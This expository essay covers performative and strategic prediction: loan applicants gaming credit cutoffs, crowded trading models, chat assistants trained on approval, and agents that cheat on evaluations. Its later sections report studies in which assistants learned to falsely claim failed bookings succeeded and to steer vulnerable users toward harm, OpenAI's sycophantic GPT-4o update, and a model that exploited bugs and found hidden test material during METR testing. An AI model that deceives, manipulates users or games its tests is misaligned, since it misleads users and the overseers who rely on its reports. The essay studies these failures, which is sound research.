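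To meet the constraint, the predictor also needs information about how its forecasts affect outcomes. If the newspaper has only ever published a forecast of 30%, it can learn from its records that runs followed 38% of the time, but not how often they would follow a different forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding data from small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes. They don't test whether what the predictor learns from them would apply to depositors or voters.

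Finally, a guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much. If staying silent leaves the chance of a run at 20%, publishing 50% would raise the odds from 1 in 4 to even, a fourfold increase, and a cautious guardrail would block it. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so these have to be honest. Bengio and colleagues argue that they probably will be, with a bound of the form

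P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm.

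Neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but couldn't confirm it. The paper contains no experiments, and for parts of the design, including how to prepare the training data, it gives only requirements. The argument for a small R applies only to harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a bank run set off by a single, moderately wrong forecast.

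## Loan applicants and traders who respond to a model

Lending belongs to the strategic regime because loan applicants care about the score a model gives them, whereas depositors who react to a forecast of a bank run don't care how their reaction affects the forecaster's accuracy. If applicants learn how a lender calculates the score, they can change what the lender sees, and records of past applicants may no longer represent current ones.

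### A game between a lender and its applicants

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant:

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that labels every case 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Jury knows what it costs people to change their features.
2. Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees the rule and may change an applicant's features from x to Δ(x), at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)).
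3. Jury's payoff is Pr{h(x) = f(Δ(x))}, the share of applicants whose final label matches h(x), the correct label for their original features.

Moving from rejection (−1) to acceptance (1) is worth 2 to an applicant, so applicants change their features only if they can win acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury commits to a rule before anyone responds, so the best rule is the one that classifies people most accurately after they respond. This rule often differs from the one that best fits the old data.

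Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those at 60 or above repay, and the rest default. A bank that lends to everyone at 60 or above makes no mistakes on its old data, with 400 loans and no defaults. The bank then publishes this cutoff. Applicants can raise their displayed score by up to 10 points without becoming any better at repaying, for instance by putting borrowed money in a savings account, and they will do so if it gets them a loan. The 100 people between 50 and 60 do this, so the bank makes 500 loans and 100 of them default.

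Raising the cutoff to 70 restores the bank's accuracy. Applicants below 60 can no longer reach it but those between 60 and 70 can, so the bank again makes 400 loans without a default. But 100 creditworthy applicants now have to pay to inflate their scores.

The new records can mislead the bank too. With a cutoff of 70, nobody displays a score between 60 and 70, because everyone in that range has moved up. Even if the bank learned which rejected applicants would have repaid, a cutoff of 61 would look as accurate on these records as 70. If the bank adopted 61, 90 people who will default would inflate their scores and get loans.

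Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning that c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The cost of adding books to a home has this form because it is the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when their cost function was somewhat wrong. They modeled the gaming rather than observing it in real spammers.

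Many lenders keep their rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who must estimate the rule from examples. Secrecy can also make the lender's decisions less accurate. Suppose the bank sets a secret cutoff of 70 because it expects sound applicants to inflate their scores. If the 100 people between 60 and 70 believe the cutoff is 60, they will not inflate their scores, and the bank will reject them all.

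### The social cost of a stricter cutoff

Accuracy doesn't measure the effort qualified applicants make to get accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes two measures of that effort. Social burden is the least effort qualified applicants would need to get accepted, whether or not they put it in, and the cost of strategy is the effort they actually put in.

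At a cutoff of 70, social burden and actual effort are equal. The 100 applicants between 60 and 70 need 5 extra points each on average, or 500 in total, and they all make the effort. At a cutoff of 75, the applicants between 65 and 75 also raise their scores by 500 points in total. The 50 applicants between 60 and 65 would need a total of 625 points to get in, but they make no effort because the cutoff is out of their reach. Social burden therefore rises to 1,125 points while actual effort stays at 500. Measuring only actual effort would miss the 50 sound applicants whom the bank now rejects.

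The burden may also be greater for some groups than for others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) extends the game to groups that differ in how hard it is for them to make the same change, and illustrates this with SAT scores in university admissions. In the bank example, suppose that half the applicants can add 10 points but the other half, who have less money, can add only 5. A cutoff of 70 produces no errors among the richer applicants but rejects 25 poorer ones who would have repaid. A cutoff of 65 produces no errors among the poorer applicants but gives loans to 25 richer ones who default. Every cutoff in between also produces 25 errors in total, so the bank can only choose how to divide them between the groups. Raising the cutoff eliminated errors in the original example because every applicant could add the same number of points.

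### Gaming and improvement

Some applicants respond by becoming better borrowers. If the 100 people with scores between 50 and 60 paid off debts and could then repay a loan, a cutoff of 60 would produce 500 loans and no defaults. Their displayed scores could match those of people who put borrowed money in a savings account. The bank could tell the two cases apart only by waiting to see who repaid or by checking where the money came from.

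Responses to a model are usually called gaming if they change only the prediction, and improvement if they also change the true outcome. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) applies this distinction to recourse, the advice a rejected applicant gets about what to change. In its hypothetical example, a company that screens software engineers has learned from past data that good candidates have either a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree teaches people something, but a busy record is easy to fake with tools that post automatic updates every day. If many applicants follow the advice to be more active on GitHub, activity will no longer indicate skill, and a retrained model may reject the people who followed it.

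König and colleagues call recourse advice performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts people whom the old model would have accepted after they followed the advice. This must hold for any mix of old and new applicants in the training data. Standard counterfactual explanations, which recommend the smallest change that reverses the model's decision, often failed this test in their experiments. Advice chosen to make the applicant qualified remained valid across a wide range of data-generating processes. Such advice requires knowing which features cause the outcome, and a lender may not know this.

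Applicants may still prefer gaming the model to improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Some manipulate because it is easier, even though it might fail and improving would guarantee acceptance. If improving is hard enough, everyone who acts manipulates.

### How people actually respond

The game assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and calculate their best response. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that everyone who gamed the rule would then stop exactly at the cutoff, so the distribution of scores would have a spike there and a gap just below it. US credit scores from 2003 show neither, although lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates. Jagadeesan and colleagues concede that this could have other causes,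 since lenders use different cutoffs, charge a range of interest rates and look at more than the score.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides more direct evidence from a field experiment in Nairobi, Kenya. The researchers recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders there do. In some weeks the app paid participants to change one behaviour, which showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. Each extra US cent per text message led participants to send about 25 more texts that week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. In other weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if a model predicted, from their phone use alone, that they had a high income or some other trait.

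Participants who saw the model's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't often moved in the wrong direction. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming the model 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

They used the measured costs to build a model that allows for gaming in advance. If β is the set of weights in the decision rule and C describes a person's costs of changing each behaviour, that person's behaviour moves from x to

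x + C⁻¹β.

The method picks the weights that predict best after this shift, so it relies less on behaviours that are easy to fake. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the new one. Participants played for cash because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining only about 2% of its variation, so the experiment is better evidence of how people game a rule than of how well a real credit score would withstand gaming.

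Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case chosen to show how standard methods fail. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to the model and 3,961 when people did. One round of retraining cut the error to 626, but reaching 1.96, close to the 1.94 of their own method, took about a thousand published rules. Retraining only on the latest data never converged. However, their method's error rose to 10.8 when its cost estimates were double the true values and ignored how the costs of different behaviours interact.

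Gaming can improve predictions. If the applicants a lender wants are also the ones who find gaming easiest, their effort to game the model helps the lender identify them. Björkegren and colleagues show a case of this in a simulation.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a simple setting like the bank example, no cutoff is stable if any fraction of people ignore the rule while everyone else responds perfectly. Suppose half the applicants never adjust their scores and the rest raise theirs exactly to the cutoff. If the cutoff is above 60 and no higher than 70, the people displaying scores just below it have not inflated their scores and would repay, so a bank that retrains will lower the cutoff. At 60, nearly everyone displaying exactly 60 has an inflated score and will default, so the bank will raise the cutoff again.

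Every cutoff from 60 to 70 now produces 50 errors. A bank that wrongly assumes everyone responds will choose 70, which forces 50 sound applicants to pay and rejects another 50. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild conditions, assuming perfect response leads to the strictest cutoff and the highest social burden of any model of behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody does worse under a lower cutoff.

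In their alternative, noisy response, each applicant responds as if the cutoff were θ + ξ, where θ is the true cutoff and ξ is a random error with mean zero. Some people aim too high and waste effort, while others fall short. The noise removes the spike and the gap, guarantees that some cutoff is at least locally stable, and makes the optimal cutoff less strict. Before deploying a model, a lender could run experiments on individuals to estimate how people respond. The credit scores and the Kenyan data support noisy responses, but they don't show that the errors are normally distributed, as they are in the model.

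Real borrowers also have options that these models leave out. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), an ethnographic study of credit scoring in Nairobi, describes borrowers who change SIM cards or borrow elsewhere to deal with their debts. Lenders have responded to defaults with more algorithmic scoring and new sources of data, so both sides keep adapting.

### Evaluating a new lending policy from old records

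A lender would like to estimate how a new policy will perform before adopting it, a task called off-policy evaluation. Inverse propensity weighting, the method used on click logs, corrects for which applicants the old policy accepted, but not for how the new policy will change the applications. Two applicants who display the same features may respond differently to the new policy because they may have started with different features and may not find them equally hard to change. The lender can't tell this from their final features alone.

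Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, solve this by changing how the bank deals with applicants. The bank doesn't publish its rule, so the first application shows a person's original features. If the bank rejects it, the applicant receives at least two personal recommendations, each with the probability of approval it would bring. She then picks the option x with the highest value of

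π(x) − α·d(x, xᵇ),

where π(x) is the probability of approval, d(x, xᵇ) is the basic difficulty of moving there from her original features xᵇ, and α is her own sensitivity to cost. She can also change nothing.

Her choice puts bounds on α. Suppose her chance of approval is 20% if she changes nothing, 50% after a change of difficulty 1, and 70% after a change of difficulty 3. If she picks the 50% option, then 0.5 − α must be greater than 0.2, so α is below 0.3. Similarly, 0.5 − α must be greater than 0.7 − 3α, so α is above 0.1. From many such choices, the bank can estimate how α varies among applicants and predict their responses to a different policy. It then combines a model of outcomes with propensity-style weights. The resulting estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the truth if either the outcome model is right or the old policy gave every relevant case some chance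 of occurring. In both cases, the bank's model of how applicants respond must also be right.

In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, the estimates approached the true value as the sample grew, while a version that assumed the wrong costs settled on a wrong answer. Vo and colleagues also used a German credit dataset of 1,000 records, expanded with 200,000 synthetic ones, but they simulated the responses and the bank's profits. No test has yet measured how real applicants respond to these recommendations. In another simulation, 1,000 people ignored the recommendations and made random changes. The resulting bias faded as the sample grew, but the number of such people stayed fixed, so a constant share of them could leave a lasting bias.

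The method also assumes that an applicant's expected outcome depends only on her final features and the bank's decision. This is reasonable for someone who has paid off a debt but wrong for the people in the bank example who inflated their scores, because they default even though they look the same as people who repay. The method therefore handles improvement but not pure gaming. It could also fail if recommendations circulated online, because people might then adjust their features before first applying.

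Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, do not model costs. They assume that people compare only a few options, and train a model to predict which features someone will report, given the chance of approval for each option. Their method needs several rounds of published policies, whereas the method of Vo and colleagues needs only one batch of records. It also covers only genuine effort, and the experiments use synthetic and partly synthetic data.

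### Trading models and the crowding curve

Traders can make a forecast less accurate without trying to deceive anyone. If many funds buy because the same model predicts a rise, their orders push the price up early and leave less of a rise to come. This effect is performative as long as the funds only trade on the forecast, but it becomes strategic when rivals learn to anticipate the model's orders and trade to influence them.

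Schmitt makes the feedback gap depend on an adoption share m, the proportion of capital or traffic that the forecaster affects. For a forecaster f with historical risk R₀(f) and deployment risk Rₘ(f), the gap is

Γₘ(f) = Rₘ(f) − R₀(f).

A crowding curve plots a model's performance against m. A test on historical data gives only the point on this curve where m is zero.

Schmitt illustrates this with a signal H that has mean 0 and variance 1. If nobody trades on it, the next price change is H plus noise with variance 0.25. A model forecasts cH, and trading on the forecast changes the price movement to

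H − γαcH + noise,

where α measures adoption and γ is how strongly the trades work against the signal. The expected squared error is then (c(1 + γα) − 1)² + 0.25. He sets γ at 1.35 and compares a bold model with c = 1, which is ideal on historical data, with a cautious one with c = 0.25. His formula gives these errors:

| Adoption α | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
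| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A ranking based on historical risk would always put the bold model first, even though it is worse than the cautious model once adoption passes about 0.44. At full adoption, the bold model's feedback gap is 1.82 and the cautious model's is −0.39. The cautious model's error falls even though the model hasn't improved, because its forecast was too small and trading on that forecast shrinks the price change towards it. A model that accounted for its own effect by forecasting H/(1 + γα) would have an error of 0.25 at every level of adoption.

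These numbers come from the formula, not from a simulation or market data. Schmitt says the illustration is not evidence about any real class of assets.

He proposes estimating the feedback gap in practice through instrumented evaluation, which uses variation in the model's actions that is unrelated to market conditions. A fund could randomise the size or timing of some small orders and use regression to separate the effect of its trades from market movements that would have happened anyway. If the response is linear and the horizon is short, the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations halves the error.

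Real markets may not respond linearly. Schmitt notes that price impact tends to grow with the square root of order size. An order 100 times as large would then move the price about 10 times as far, so a fund that extrapolated linearly from its small orders would greatly overestimate the impact of large ones. A fund also can't randomise how many of its rivals use the same signal. It can measure the effect of its own orders at the current level of adoption, but not the rest of the crowding curve, unless adoption varies for an unrelated reason, such as a data vendor releasing the signal to clients in stages.

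There is evidence that crowding matters. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar positions sold them at the same time. *From Risk Scoring to Risk Allocation* (2026) cites this episode and later studies in which measures of crowding predicted the risk of extreme losses. It argues that risk monitors should look for positions that many traders share, whereas most look for unusual ones. Schmitt also cites research showing that published patterns in stock returns lose predictive power once they become widely known.

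Both findings fit his argument, but neither tests his formula. The 2007 losses involved funds selling their holdings at the same time, which the formula doesn't include, and a published pattern may fade partly because it was a coincidence. No one has yet tested whether two models trading in a real market would swap ranks as adoption grew, or at what share of adoption. Schmitt suggests running such comparisons first in market simulators, with opponents that learn from the model's orders.

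## Assistants trained on their users' approval

Loan applicants who inflate their scores do so deliberately, but training a chat assistant on its users' approval can select answers for their effect on the score even when neither the users nor the engineers are trying to game it.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

After an answer, a user may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or just keep using the assistant. The company can average these reactions to compare two versions of the assistant. It can also use them as rewards in training, which makes well-liked answers more likely. If it does both, it scores the assistant on the same reactions it trains the assistant to get.

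Users may approve of an answer because it is good or because it gives them a false impression of its quality. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether their business plans are sound, and 600 of the plans are weak. A candid assistant gets a thumbs-up from half the people with weak plans and 90% of the others, or 660 in all. An assistant that praises every plan gets a thumbs-up from 90% of all users, or 900. The second assistant scores higher on approval, although it is wrong about 600 plans.

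The assistant is in the performative regime as long as the company doesn't update it. Its praise changes what users believe about their plans, and therefore how they rate the answer, but nothing has selected the praise for that effect. The regime becomes strategic once the company trains the next version on the ratings, just as it did when engineers kept the best-scoring variants of the traffic program. An exposure log records which version answered each user, but not why the user approved.

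### Fitting users or changing them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can lower its loss by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable.

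An assistant's group of users can change because some leave or because those who stay develop new tastes. Departures alone can raise an approval score. If 700 users approve of 80% of answers and 300 equally active users approve of 40%, average approval is 68%. When the 300 leave, it rises to 80%, even though no answer has improved and nobody has changed their mind.

Krueger and colleagues don't consider such shifts bad in themselves. A collision warning, for example, changes its own data by making drivers brake, as it is meant to. They are concerned about learners that perform better because of a shift their designers didn't want. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they built small tests to find out which training methods lead learners to act on it.

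In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second adds about 0.25 to the first number's error but eliminates the second's, so the total falls to about 1.25.

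Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this behavior, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, regardless of the effect on the next step. Krueger and colleagues then kept the task and loss function the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5. Those that happened to do so had lower errors, so the selection step copied them.

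Making a learner short-sighted did not reliably prevent this either. In another test, an agent was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward, and cooperating lowered that reward but raised the reward at the next step. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so it was often cooperating when the reward for its previous cooperation arrived.

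Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's steering goes to the next to arrive. It reduced unwanted behaviour in these tests to near the ordinary level, except in some cases with small populations. It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where each article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and readers who disliked what they saw came less often. Population-based training made this recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them but doesn't show how large they are on real news sites.

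### Assistants that learned to exploit simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and repeated the process until the ratings levelled off.

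In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when told about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drinking, theft or violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine. When users asked whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and they also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

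Most people in therapy would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The assistant learned to identify these users and behaved normally with the rest.

Training favours this targeting because it raises average approval. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.94, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 2.14. Giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable users, and sound advice to the rest, earns 8.02. That is 0.08 points more than sound advice for everyone, a difference that a company watching average approval would hardly notice.

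Even when the groups differed only in favourite colour, the assistant learned to target people who liked red. In another version, half the users were gameable but their opening messages were no different from anyone else's, so the assistant could identify them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users. Some mistakes of this kind are to be expected, because with the ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 60%.

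Standard tests were poor at detecting the problem. On benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users had been gameable. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training set. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead.

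All of these users were simulated, and some settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed. The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting changes in people. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming because the assistant exploits users' existing weaknesses. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, which would alter users' preferences or values.

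Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that draw conclusions about people's minds, cites a more recent study of models trained to be warmer. These models made more errors and agreed with users more, especially when users expressed sadness, while their scores on standard capability tests stayed fairly stable. Warmth can therefore make an assistant less reliable even if nobody trains it on ratings.

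### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how much each change contributed, so it supports the approval explanation without proving it.

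The model then went through the usual checks:

- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those for behaviour.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares them with the rest, users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test required before release measured sycophancy.

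OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it released the model.

The A/B test had a comparison group that the new system had not affected, which hospitals struggle to provide. But the comparison group couldn't make up for a poor outcome measure, just as it couldn't in the search experiments that counted only clicks. Training had rewarded approval, among other things, and approval can rise when answers get worse.

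OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even if A/B results look good. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help with answers people later regret, but it would not help if an assistant gradually changed what satisfies them, because the later ratings would then be as endogenous as the early ones.

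### Evidence that users change

Among the studies that *Mental AI* reviews, Glickman and Sharot (2025) provide the clearest experimental evidence that an AI system can alter a person's later judgements. After people interacted with biased AI systems, their own perceptual, emotional and social judgements changed, and they could underestimate how much of the change came from the AI. The experiments do not establish that an AI system alters how a person rates it.

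Evidence from longer use is mixed. One study compared people's social media posts over time and interviewed users of companion chatbots. Users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. People choose whether to use a companion, and may start when their lives are getting harder, so the study can't establish that the chatbots caused either change. A 12-week preregistered trial of a conversational programme found improvements in anxiety and well-being, but the benefit depended on users' loneliness, social support and attachment style.

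An assistant that changes its users may be doing them good. But even a beneficial change complicates evaluation, because the users have changed somewhat between their early and later ratings.

### Assessing a person the system has influenced

The problem becomes harder when the system's task is to assess the person. An app may estimate someone's mood or personality and check the estimate against what they later report. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which examines mental-health inference from young people's private messages, notes that evaluations commonly compare a model's predictions with labels or self-reports. It adds that evidence of a behaviour is not direct evidence of how the person judged what happened. This difficulty exists even if the model has never influenced anyone.

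As with clinical scores, effective help can make a correct prediction look wrong, and a harmful response can make a prediction come true. The Springer Nature essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* gives the example of a system that predicts someone will withdraw from other people and starts recommending fewer unfamiliar activities. The person's life narrows, and the prediction appears to have been right.

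*Mental AI* is a longer treatment by the same author. It separates four things that such a system can change:

- the person's underlying state, such as how anxious they are;
- how they understand and report that state;
- what they say and do, which others may take as evidence of it;
- how institutions treat them, for example in access to care or jobs.

People's words and behaviour can change without their feelings or personalities changing. Someone may start to call a feeling "anxiety" without feeling any worse. In an experiment on automated job interviews, applicants who expected an algorithm to evaluate them gave shorter answers and presented themselves less deceptively, but this is no reason to think their personalities changed.

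The preprint also distinguishes external from reflexive criteria. Body temperature is external because its meaning doesn't depend on whether the person accepts the system's label, while self-reported anxiety is reflexive because people are partly interpreting themselves when they report it. An intervention can also change the standard people use to rate themselves, an effect psychologists call response shift. They may then report a different level of anxiety even though they feel the same.

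To separate influence from accuracy, the preprint proposes comparing a policy that uses the system's inference with a clearly specified alternative:

Δ(Y) = Y(policy that uses the inference) − Y(comparison policy).

Researchers would estimate this separately for each outcome Y. They also have to choose the comparison carefully, because comparing against withholding the inference measures a different effect than comparing against presenting it as one of several possibilities.

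Suppose a system labels 200 people as anxious. It uses the label to decide what to ask and suggest for a random half, and stores the label without using it for the rest. A month later, 75 of the first 100 describe themselves as anxious, compared with 60 of the other 100. The 60% is the better measure of how accurate the labels were, and the difference of 15 percentage points is the estimated effect of acting on them. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 2 to 28 points.

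This still leaves open whether the conversations made people more anxious or only taught them the word. Interviewers who don't know the labels could assess everyone. If they judged 60 people in each group to be anxious, the conversations more likely changed how people described themselves than how anxious they were. But interviewers also rely on what people tell them, so the researchers would also want evidence from behaviour or physiology. The researchers could also let some users reject the label. If those users moved towards it less, the system probably caused some of the agreement in the other group.

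The preprint has not been peer reviewed and reports no new data, and the studies it reviews support only separate links in the chain. It does specify results that would count against it, and its central claim about evaluation would fail if independent criteria consistently led to the same conclusions as criteria exposed to the system. That comparison seems more urgent than the preprint's broader theory, since anyone with a deployed mood-tracking app could run it.

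### Is approval part of what users want?

A defender of approval training could reply that users are the best judges of what helps them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Some people ask for comfort rather than criticism, and a company that overrides their ratings because it thinks it knows better is paternalistic. This argument has considerable merit, particularly for tone, where the user can see everything that matters.

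The reply is weaker when the user can't see what matters. In the booking experiment, the user is happy with the answer until they arrive without a ticket. Approval can also be a poor guide when the user is ill, because they may sincerely approve of an answer that makes things worse. Tahseen (2026) argues in *When AI Colludes* that developers should treat the clinical reliability of training and preference data as a criterion for trustworthy AI.

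The GPT-4o case suggests that immediate approval and later judgement can differ on a large scale. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but two days after the full release OpenAI concluded that it was not meeting expectations. However, OpenAI does not report that the same people changed their minds, and its conclusion rested partly on internal signals. Asking users to rate an answer immediately and again after living with its consequences would provide stronger evidence.

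If approval rises after an update, a company can use three outside measures to find out why. It can collect delayed ratings from the same users, have checkers who never see the ratings judge accuracy, and show the new answers to people who have never used the new version. The expected results differ by explanation:

| Measure | The answers improved | The answers mislead people | Users have grown to like the new style |
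|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Same users' delayed rating | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Accuracy according to outside checkers | Higher | Lower | No higher |
| Approval from people new to the version | Higher | Higher | No higher |

In clear cases, any two of the outside measures can identify the explanation. Real updates will usually involve a mix of all three explanations, and each measure has gaps. Delayed ratings miss the users who left. Checkers can verify a booking but not advice about whether to end a marriage. People new to the version don't know the asker's circumstances, so they may dislike an answer that suited the asker.

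Under the third explanation, measurement also can't settle which changes in users' tastes are acceptable. People's tastes change for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument, so a rule that an assistant must never change them would be too strict. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the learner's incentive to change people rather than give it an incentive to keep them as they are. For an assistant, that would mean not rewarding it for approval produced by its own influence on users, which requires estimating how much of the approval came from that influence.

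Delayed ratings may also arrive after the model has been updated. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or one every two to three months. At that pace, a rating collected three months after an answer would often come after the next version was in use, unless the company kept some users on the old one.

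## Agents that interfere with or recognise their own tests

A chat assistant trained on approval can raise its score only through the people who rate it. An agent, which works through a task in many steps by running programs and using other tools, may also have access to the files and programs that make up its test.

An agent can affect its own score in two ways. It can change the scoring or the information the scoring relies on, as the traffic forecaster did when she closed the parallel road. Or it can leave the scoring alone and behave differently when its situation resembles a test, like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras. If the agent interferes with the scoring, the score misstates what happened in the test. If its behaviour depends on being tested, the score can accurately record the test and still be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use.

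### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sums up a model's ability as its 50% time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines this as the human completion time of software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. People do the tasks first, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and analysts fit a curve to its successes and failures. In the usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

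P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In some runs, the model uncovered hidden test material. Keeping test data out of the training set is therefore not enough if an agent can find the data during the test.

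The estimate depended on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate is beyond the suite's reliable range |

A small example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at tasks that take people 40 hours. It solves 3 within the rules, fails 3 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the analyst discards those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. The estimated time horizon would therefore be below, equal to or above 40 hours, respectively.

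Counting cheating as failure shows how long a task the model will complete within the rules. This may understate its ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task without it. If cheating counts as success, the result shows how long a task the model can get the scorer to pass by any means. That partly reflects real skill at finding flaws, but this skill shouldn't be measured in hours, because the human times are for solving the task properly.

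Discarding the runs in which the model cheated can bias the estimate of its ability if cheating is related to difficulty. A model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining runs would then be unusually easy. A hospital has the same problem if it learns about untreated patients only from those whom doctors chose not to treat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

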